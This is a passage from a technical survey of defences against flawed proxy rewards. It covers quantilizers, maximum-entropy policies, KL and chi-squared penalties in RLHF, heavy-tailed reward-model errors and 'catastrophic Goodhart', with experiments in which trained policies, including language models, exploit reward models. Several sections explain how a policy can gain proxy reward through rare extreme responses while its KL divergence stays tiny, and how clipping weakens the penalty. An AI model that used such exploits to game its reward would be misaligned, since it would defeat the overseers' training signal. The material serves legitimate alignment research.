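The maximum entropy policy earns only 0.6 in this task, even at its best temperature, because it prefers the overrated action to the good ones at every temperature, as in the earlier example with 1,000 actions. If the proxy reward were capped at 10 before training, the policy would earn 7.8 at β = 1, the same as the best quantilizer in the table, but the designer would have to know where to put the cap.

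A quantilizer requires a similar choice, the value of q. The proxy reward keeps rising as q falls, so it gives no sign that the true return peaks near q = 5%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this criticism, describing a knob that seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected error. Both questions also apply to maximum entropy methods.

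Long tasks are also difficult for quantilizers, and MIRI notes that ordinary ones behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires six particular moves in a row, each with a reference probability of 10% and each ranked highest by the proxy. The reference has a one-in-a-million probability of making all six. A 10% quantilizer applied at every step would make them with certainty, but if it were applied once to complete sequences of moves, the probability of disaster would be at most one in 100,000. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs*, an online post, extends the idea to whole policies in a Markov decision process with an unknown penalty in the reward, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

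Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately poor proxies, using recordings of human play as the reference. In a driving task, the proxy rewarded being far to the right instead of reaching the finish. In a hopping task, it rewarded leaning forward. In a pinball game, it was the ordinary score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward subtracted a penalty for doing this. Ordinary reinforcement learning achieved a high proxy reward and a low true reward in all three tasks. The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. They clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, with q = 1%, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

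Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's condition, so the theory doesn't explain where the method succeeded. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of recordings, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem. They also could improve little on imitation unless the recordings that scored well on the proxy were truly better than the rest.

### Training on a more pessimistic reward

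A designer who can name the possible mistakes in the reward has a better option than choosing a temperature and hoping that the robust set covers them. Eysenbach and Levine prove that for any collection of possible rewards, some training reward makes the maximum entropy policy the best worst-case policy for that collection. Their proof uses the training reward r(s,a) = log π*(a|s), where π* is the best worst-case policy. At β = 1, the maximum entropy policy for this reward is π* itself.

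This gives no practical help on its own, because the reward encodes the solution to the robust problem, which the designer must therefore solve first. The reward also provides no useful lower bound, since its maximum entropy objective is zero at the optimum, whatever π* earns on the task. Eysenbach and Levine call it a "magical reward function" and suggest only that someone might solve the hard problem once and reuse the result.

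Their practical method is the search mentioned earlier, for a training reward r* whose robust set contains the designer's whole list. With a reference policy included, the condition for each listed reward rᵢ is

Σₐ π0(a|s) exp( β(r*(s,a) − rᵢ(s,a)) ) ≤ 1 in every state.

By the reward theorem, any policy's regularized value under r* is then at most its return under the worst reward on the list. The designer searches for the r* and the policy that make this lower bound as high as possible. In Eysenbach and Levine's version, which uses the plain entropy bonus, r* cannot exceed any listed reward for any action. Their algorithm alternates between finding the best r* for the current policy, which is a convex problem, and finding the maximum entropy policy for the current r*.

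In the thousand-action example, suppose the designer suspects that the action with a proxy reward of 20 might really be worth −100, and lists both possibilities. The search gives that action an extremely low training reward, which raises the floor from −100 to 0. The designer doesn't need to know how likely either possibility is.

In that case, training on the lower of the two rewards for each action would have worked too. This method fails when the listed rewards disagree about which actions are good. Suppose action X is worth 6 under one reward and 0 under the other, action Y is worth 0 and 6, and action Z is worth 2 under both. The lower rewards are 0, 0 and 2, so a program trained on them chooses Z and earns 2. Choosing X half the time and Y the other half would earn an average of 3 under either reward.

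Whether the search finds this better policy depends on the temperature. For a single decision with a uniform reference, the highest floor it can reach is

max over π of [ min over i of −(1/β) log E_π[ exp(−βrᵢ) ] ],

which penalizes a policy for mixing good and bad outcomes. The penalty shrinks as β falls.

| β | Policy found | Certified floor | Actual worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always Z | 2.00 | 2 |
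| 0.1 | X and Y equally | 2.56 | 3 |
| 0.01 | X and Y equally | 2.96 | 3 |

A high temperature usually keeps the policy close to the reference, but here the designer also chooses the training reward and can make it extreme enough to compensate. The remaining gap exists because the robust set contains many rewards besides the two on the list. Eysenbach and Levine give the same explanation for why their method reached only 91% of the best worst-case reward in the five-action test. They ran the test at a temperature of 1, so a higher temperature might have closed part of the gap.

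The method depends on which rewards the designer lists. A reward outside the robust set of r* has no certified floor, and adding a reward to the list can lower the floor but never raise it. Suppose the designer suspects all 1,000 actions equally and lists 1,000 rewards, each of which makes a different action worth −100 and the rest worth 0. The policy with the best worst case then chooses uniformly at random and has a floor of −0.1. If another action, such as standing still, is worth 0 under every listed reward, the policy with the best worst case always takes that action.

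## Heavy-tailed errors and the evidence from language models

Nobody can list every reward that people might really want a language model to pursue, so searching over listed rewards doesn't help, and developers mostly rely on a KL penalty instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers usually assume that a person prefers response a to response b with probability 1/(1 + exp(r'(b) − r'(a))), which is the Bradley–Terry model. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, with the KL penalty for moving away from the model they started with.

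In the notation above, the prompt is the state and a whole response is a single action. The reward model's score is the proxy r, and the starting model is the reference policy π0, which is a far better reference than a policy that picks tokens at random. The strength of the guarantee depends on how often π0 produces responses that the reward model scores far too highly.

### Light and heavy tails

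The penalty for an error Δ is (1/β) log E_π0[exp(βΔ)]. If errors under the reference policy π0 are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the penalty is βσ²/2, which is finite at every temperature. If the chance of an error above x is e⁻ˣ, the penalty is finite only for β below 1, so a designer can still obtain a lower bound by raising the temperature until β falls below 1.

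Suppose instead that the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. Very large errors are still rare, and the average error is only 1.5. But exp(βx) eventually outgrows x³ for every positive β, so the exponential average is infinite at every temperature. No finite budget covers this error, and the floor is minus infinity however random the policy is.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if exp(tx) times the chance of exceeding x grows without limit for every positive t. The 1/x³ distribution meets this definition, while the normal and e⁻ˣ distributions are light-tailed. A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed under this definition, but this makes little practical difference. If the largest error is a million and its reference probability is 10⁻¹⁸, then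 (1/β) log E[exp(β × error)] under the reference policy is about 999,959 at β = 1 and still about 959,000 at β = 0.001.

### High proxy reward with almost no divergence

An infinite bound shows only that the proof fails, but Kwa and colleagues show that the protection itself also fails. For any heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite average, they construct policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

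The construction sets a high threshold t and raises the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, where c is a constant. These responses add at least c to the average reward, because each scores more than t. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) log( (c/t) / P(r > t) ). For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

Suppose the error is the 1/x³ error with c = 10 and the true reward always lies between 0 and 1, so nearly all of a very high score is error. The last column gives the largest rise in average error that the same KL divergence would allow if the error were normal with standard deviation 1.

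| Threshold | Reference probability of exceeding it | New probability | KL divergence | Rise in average error | Largest rise for a normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 1.06 | 15 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference 99.999% of the time and gains 15 units of proxy reward, but its true reward can change by at most 0.00001. A larger c would give a larger gain, so the regularized value has no maximum at any temperature. The formula for the maximum entropy policy also doesn't define a policy here, because its normalizing constant Z is infinite.

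Kwa and colleagues extend the result from distributions of reward to policies that choose one token at a time. The extension requires that each token has a predictable effect (it is added to the text) and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both conditions hold in ordinary RLHF. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under these policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. None of these steps requires the error to be independent of the true reward.

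The name overstates the harm in the table, where training achieves nothing. Training does harm only if some responses are both overrated and extremely bad. If the true reward of such responses has no lower limit, a tiny share of them can do unlimited damage.

The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together during training, in which case the true reward could also rise. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as some RLHF systems do. Making a rare exploit more extreme adds little divergence, and a policy could offset this by giving up some quality in its ordinary responses.

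A designer can rule out the construction by limiting the proxy reward to a fixed range. If the proxy lies between 0 and R, the maximum entropy policy makes no response more than exp(βR) times as likely as it is under the reference. If the proxy is also never below the true reward, the average error under the policy is at most exp(βR) times the average under the reference, even if the error is heavy-tailed. The same kind of bound holds for a quantilizer. In the earlier example with one bad action among a thousand, this gives a lower bound of −0.74 on the true return at β = 0.1. The true return is −0.73, and the exponential formula gave −50.92. At β = 1 the factor exp(βR) is 485 million, so the bound is useless.

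Limiting the reward can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If the designer limits its rewards to a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond that range.

### Independent errors and dependent ones

Kwa and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion for light-tailed errors, but only by assuming that the error is independent of the true reward under the reference policy. Under that assumption, if the true reward has no upper limit, its expected value grows without limit as the temperature falls.

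A short calculation shows why. The maximum entropy policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(βr), which equals exp(βr') exp(βΔ). If r' and Δ are independent, the second factor cancels when we average r'. The policy therefore earns exactly the true reward it would have earned by training on r' at the same temperature. (The exponential averages have to be finite at that temperature, so at low temperatures the argument covers normal errors but not errors with an e⁻ˣ tail.)

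Some of the divergence still goes toward raising the error instead of the true reward. Suppose the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1 and the error is normal with standard deviation 2. With a KL divergence of 10, training on the true reward would raise it by 4.5, while training on the proxy raises it by 2.0. The error removes more than half of the gain, but more training never lowers the true reward.

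However, Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues on real language models, in which the true reward started to fall once the divergence grew large enough. If the errors in those experiments were light-tailed, they can't have been independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with large errors have features that people dislike.

Assumptions weaker than independence are not enough for the result to hold. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, but it is large only when the true reward lies between −1 and 1. If we keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and then raise the threshold, the average true reward stays bounded. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the selection favours true rewards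 near the top of that interval.

A quantilizer also keeps only responses above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that under this kind of selection, if the error is independent and heavy-tailed, with a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the average true reward falls back to the reference's as the threshold rises. With such errors, a quantilizer that keeps a very small share of responses therefore gains almost no true reward over the reference, although its limit on harm still holds.

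### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. As a more realistic reference, they also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and the larger model's scores on the chat texts looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

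Samples like these reveal little about very rare responses, so the researchers also ran an automated search for text with a high score. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. In the heavy-tailed construction, by contrast, a policy can gain a large reward with almost no divergence.

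The evidence supports light tails for these two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Also, a policy with a KL divergence of 30 from the reference typically produces responses about 10¹³ times as likely as they were under the reference, and 16,000 samples are too few to show the errors on such responses.

The other reservation is that the measurements are of the proxy reward, not its error. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for the error to be heavy-tailed when the proxy is not. But this can happen if a reward model gives an ordinary score to a response that does enormous harm, and measuring scores alone cannot detect it.

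### A penalty that needs only a finite variance

The chi-squared divergence protects against errors about which the designer knows much less. Write the policy's average error as an average over the reference, with each response weighted by π/π0. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

E_π[Δ] ≤ √( 1 + χ²(π‖π0) ) · √( E_π0[Δ²] ), where 1 + χ²(π‖π0) = E_π[ π/π0 ].

The right side is finite whenever the mean squared error under the reference is finite, as it is for the 1/x³ error. It also grows across the policies in the table on heavy tails, because their chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 to 100 million while their KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003.

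*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method, χPO, on this fact. χPO changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a KL-regularized policy to human comparisons without training a separate reward model. With this change, the policy is regularized by both the KL and chi-squared divergences. If the reward lies between 0 and R, the KL penalty alone allows a response to become up to about exp(βR) times as likely as under the reference policy. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers this limit to roughly 1 + βR.

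Their illustration has four possible responses. The reference gives response A half the time, B and C with probability 1/(2n) each, and D otherwise, where n is the number of human comparisons. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. With n = 1,000, there is a 14% chance that neither B nor C appears in the data. The learner then can't tell which of the two is better, and may learn a proxy that assigns a reward of 1 to C and 0 to B. The two penalties give the following results with this proxy.

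| β | KL penalty: probability of C | KL penalty: true return | Both penalties: probability of C | Both penalties: true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 3% | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.44 |
| 13.8 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.49 |
| 20 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.00 | 2.4% | 0.49 |

The KL penalty does well at β = 6.9, so it doesn't fail at every temperature in this example. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that it can. But doubling β halves the true return under the KL penalty and hardly changes it under the combined penalty. This gives the combined penalty an advantage for designers who can't measure the true return.

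Their theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward is bounded, and that the set of policies contains the best regularized one. With a suitable temperature, the policy's true reward falls short of any competitor's by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is the average of π/π0 under the competitor. The bound is therefore smaller for competitors close to the reference. However, the constant grows like exp(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5.

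### When the KL bound is the better one

The chi-squared bound needs a weaker assumption, but it loosens much faster as the KL divergence grows. For a normal error with standard deviation σ, choosing the best λ in the general inequality shows that a policy with KL divergence K has an average error of at most σ√(2K). The chi-squared divergence of the same policy is always at least exp(K) − 1.

At a KL divergence of 1, the KL bound on the error is 1.4 standard deviations, and the chi-squared bound is at least 1.3. At a divergence of 10, the bounds are 4.5 and at least 148, and at 30 they are 7.7 and at least 3 million. Policies trained on language often reach divergences this large. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Wang, Liu and Blanchet found that nine training methods reached their best results at KL divergences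 between 27 and 45. At these divergences, only the KL bound is small enough to be useful, and it holds only if the errors are light-tailed.

Wang and colleagues apply the KL bound to the absolute size of the error. The bound's exponential term depends only on the reference, so it stays the same throughout training. The KL divergence does change, and developers can estimate it from samples, which is a good reason to monitor it even if they don't penalize it.

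The same trade-off limits the theory in Tang, Chen and He's *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026). They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the reward model's mean squared error on its own training data is known. The policy's average error is then at most the root mean squared error times √(1 + χ²), where χ² is now the divergence between the policy's prompts and responses and those in the training data. Suppose the root mean squared error is 0.1 and the prompts are unchanged. For a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of one in 1,000, the bound is 3.2, although no error can exceed 1. The bound can therefore give almost no assurance about a policy even when its reward model is accurate on the training data.

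Tang and colleagues also analyse clipping, which weakens the KL guarantee. Developers estimate the KL penalty from sampled responses, and they often clip each log-ratio log(π/π0) to keep rare extreme values from destabilizing training. Suppose a policy always gives a response whose reference probability is e⁻¹⁰⁰. Its KL divergence is 100, but with clipping at 10 the penalty is only 10. At β = 1, the clipped objective is therefore 90 higher than the unclipped one, too high to serve as a lower bound.

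Tang and colleagues derive a threshold that balances this distortion against sampling noise. With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each and 95% confidence, their rule clips about 14% of the log-ratios. This suits their aim of estimating the objective accurately, but it is risky as protection against a bad proxy, because the largest log-ratios belong to the responses whose probability training has raised most. The paper's argument is theoretical, and no experiment tests how much clipping matters in practice.

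### How much the penalties help in training

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested both penalties on tasks with flawed proxies. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the proxy may be wrong by any amount. This covers, for example, a traffic controller rewarded for the average speed of cars, which is a fair measure of traffic flow until the controller learns to block the on-ramps.

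Their guarantee follows from splitting the proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. If each gain is measured against the reference in standard deviations of the reward concerned, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) ].

For example, with ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a chi-squared divergence of 4 guarantee a true gain of at least 1. If the same proxy gain required a divergence of 16, the guarantee would allow a loss of up to 0.5. The divergence compares how often the policies visit each state-action pair, not just their action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities generally can't give such a guarantee, because a small change to those probabilities in one state can lead to states the reference policy never visits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026)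 builds on the same correlation assumption.

They trained five policies for each setting. The table gives the median true return at the best penalty weight; higher is better.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
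| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions |
| Watering tomatoes (grid world) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than its reference. The ordinary KL penalty prevented this in all five tasks, which is strong evidence that it reduces reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a proxy reward. Its gains over the reference were much smaller than the losses it prevented. For the language model, it prevented a loss of 7.2 and gained 0.44. The chi-squared penalty gained 0.57, but the difference between the two gains is smaller than the spread between training runs with the KL penalty.

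Penalizing a policy for taking different actions from a reference policy can fail in insulin dosing, where the proxy reward favors spending less on insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin each time, so that its actions stay close to the reference while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty for visiting different states from the reference increases as the glucose drifts. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

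These results are a best case for every penalty because the researchers chose the penalty weights using the true return, which a designer with only a proxy can't do. For the language model, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, and they found that enough training could exploit it too.

Part of a penalty's benefit may also come from stopping the policy before its true reward starts to fall. When Wang and colleagues trained policies without a KL penalty, the true reward rose at first and fell only later. Developers who could measure the true reward could stop training at its peak.

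Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, agree that KL penalties reduce reward hacking but argue that controlling the probability of every token restricts the policy too much. Their reward model, InfoRM, learns a compressed representation of each response that is meant to keep only what matters to human preferences. They report that, across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model were outliers in this representation. They therefore penalize a response for its distance from the starting model's responses in this representation, so that harmless changes of wording add little to the penalty.

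### Pessimism about the reward model itself

Another approach is to lower the reward where the reward model's score is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score for each response with a probability distribution p over possible rewards. As in the earlier treatment of uncertain dynamics, an adversary can change p subject to a KL penalty, which lowers the score to a pessimistic reward of −(1/β) log E_p[ exp(−βr) ].

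Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 5 and the other two give it −5. The average is 3. The pessimistic reward is 2.05 at β = 0.1 and −3.39 at β = 1, and it approaches the lowest score, −5, as β grows. Hahami and colleagues use this formula to connect three rules that developers already use. The formula approaches the average as β goes to 0 and the minimum as β grows, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average gives the formula's exact value when p is normal. In this example, however, the variance rule gives −13 at β = 2, far below any of the ten scores.

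The formula depends on the distribution p being accurate. If all ten models learned the same mistake from similar data, their scores agree, and the pessimistic reward equals the mistaken score. Heavy lower tails in p also make the exponential average unstable. For such distributions, Hahami and colleagues suggest using a measure based on the worst few percent of outcomes, such as CVaR. Their paper is theoretical, and they trained no policies.

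Wang and colleagues trained policies against an adversary that, for each prompt, may alter the rewards of all the responses by a total of at most ε. The policy minimizes its worst-case *regret* instead of maximizing its worst-case reward. Regret is the gap between the policy's own reward and the best that any policy could earn under the same altered reward.

Suppose two responses have proxy rewards of 2 and 1, and ε = 2. Maximizing the worst-case reward means choosing each response half the time, while minimizing the worst-case regret means choosing the one with the higher proxy reward 75% of the time. The regret version therefore makes more use of the proxy's ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that it gets at least as much true reward as the other version whenever the proxy ranks all responses correctly. Their result doesn't cover the most dangerous errors, where the proxy ranks a bad response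 first.

They tested the idea on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, with one reward model as the proxy and a stronger one in place of the true reward. The two agreed on 85.7% of comparisons. None of the methods included an explicit KL penalty, but the regret method's budget ε grew with the KL divergence. The table gives the highest gain in "true" reward during training for selected methods, averaged over five runs. GRPO is a relative of PPO that compares responses to the same prompt.

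| Method | Highest true gain | Proxy gain at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Earlier version of InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

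The regret method did best, but the other protective methods in the table all did worse than plain GRPO. Maximizing the worst-case reward, which the theorems say maximum entropy policies do, had the lowest peak. The adversary in this test had a different set of alterations from the one behind the KL penalty, so the result isn't direct evidence against that penalty, but it shows how much useful improvement a policy can lose by guarding against the wrong set of errors. Even for the best method, the proxy gain at the peak was nearly twice the true gain.
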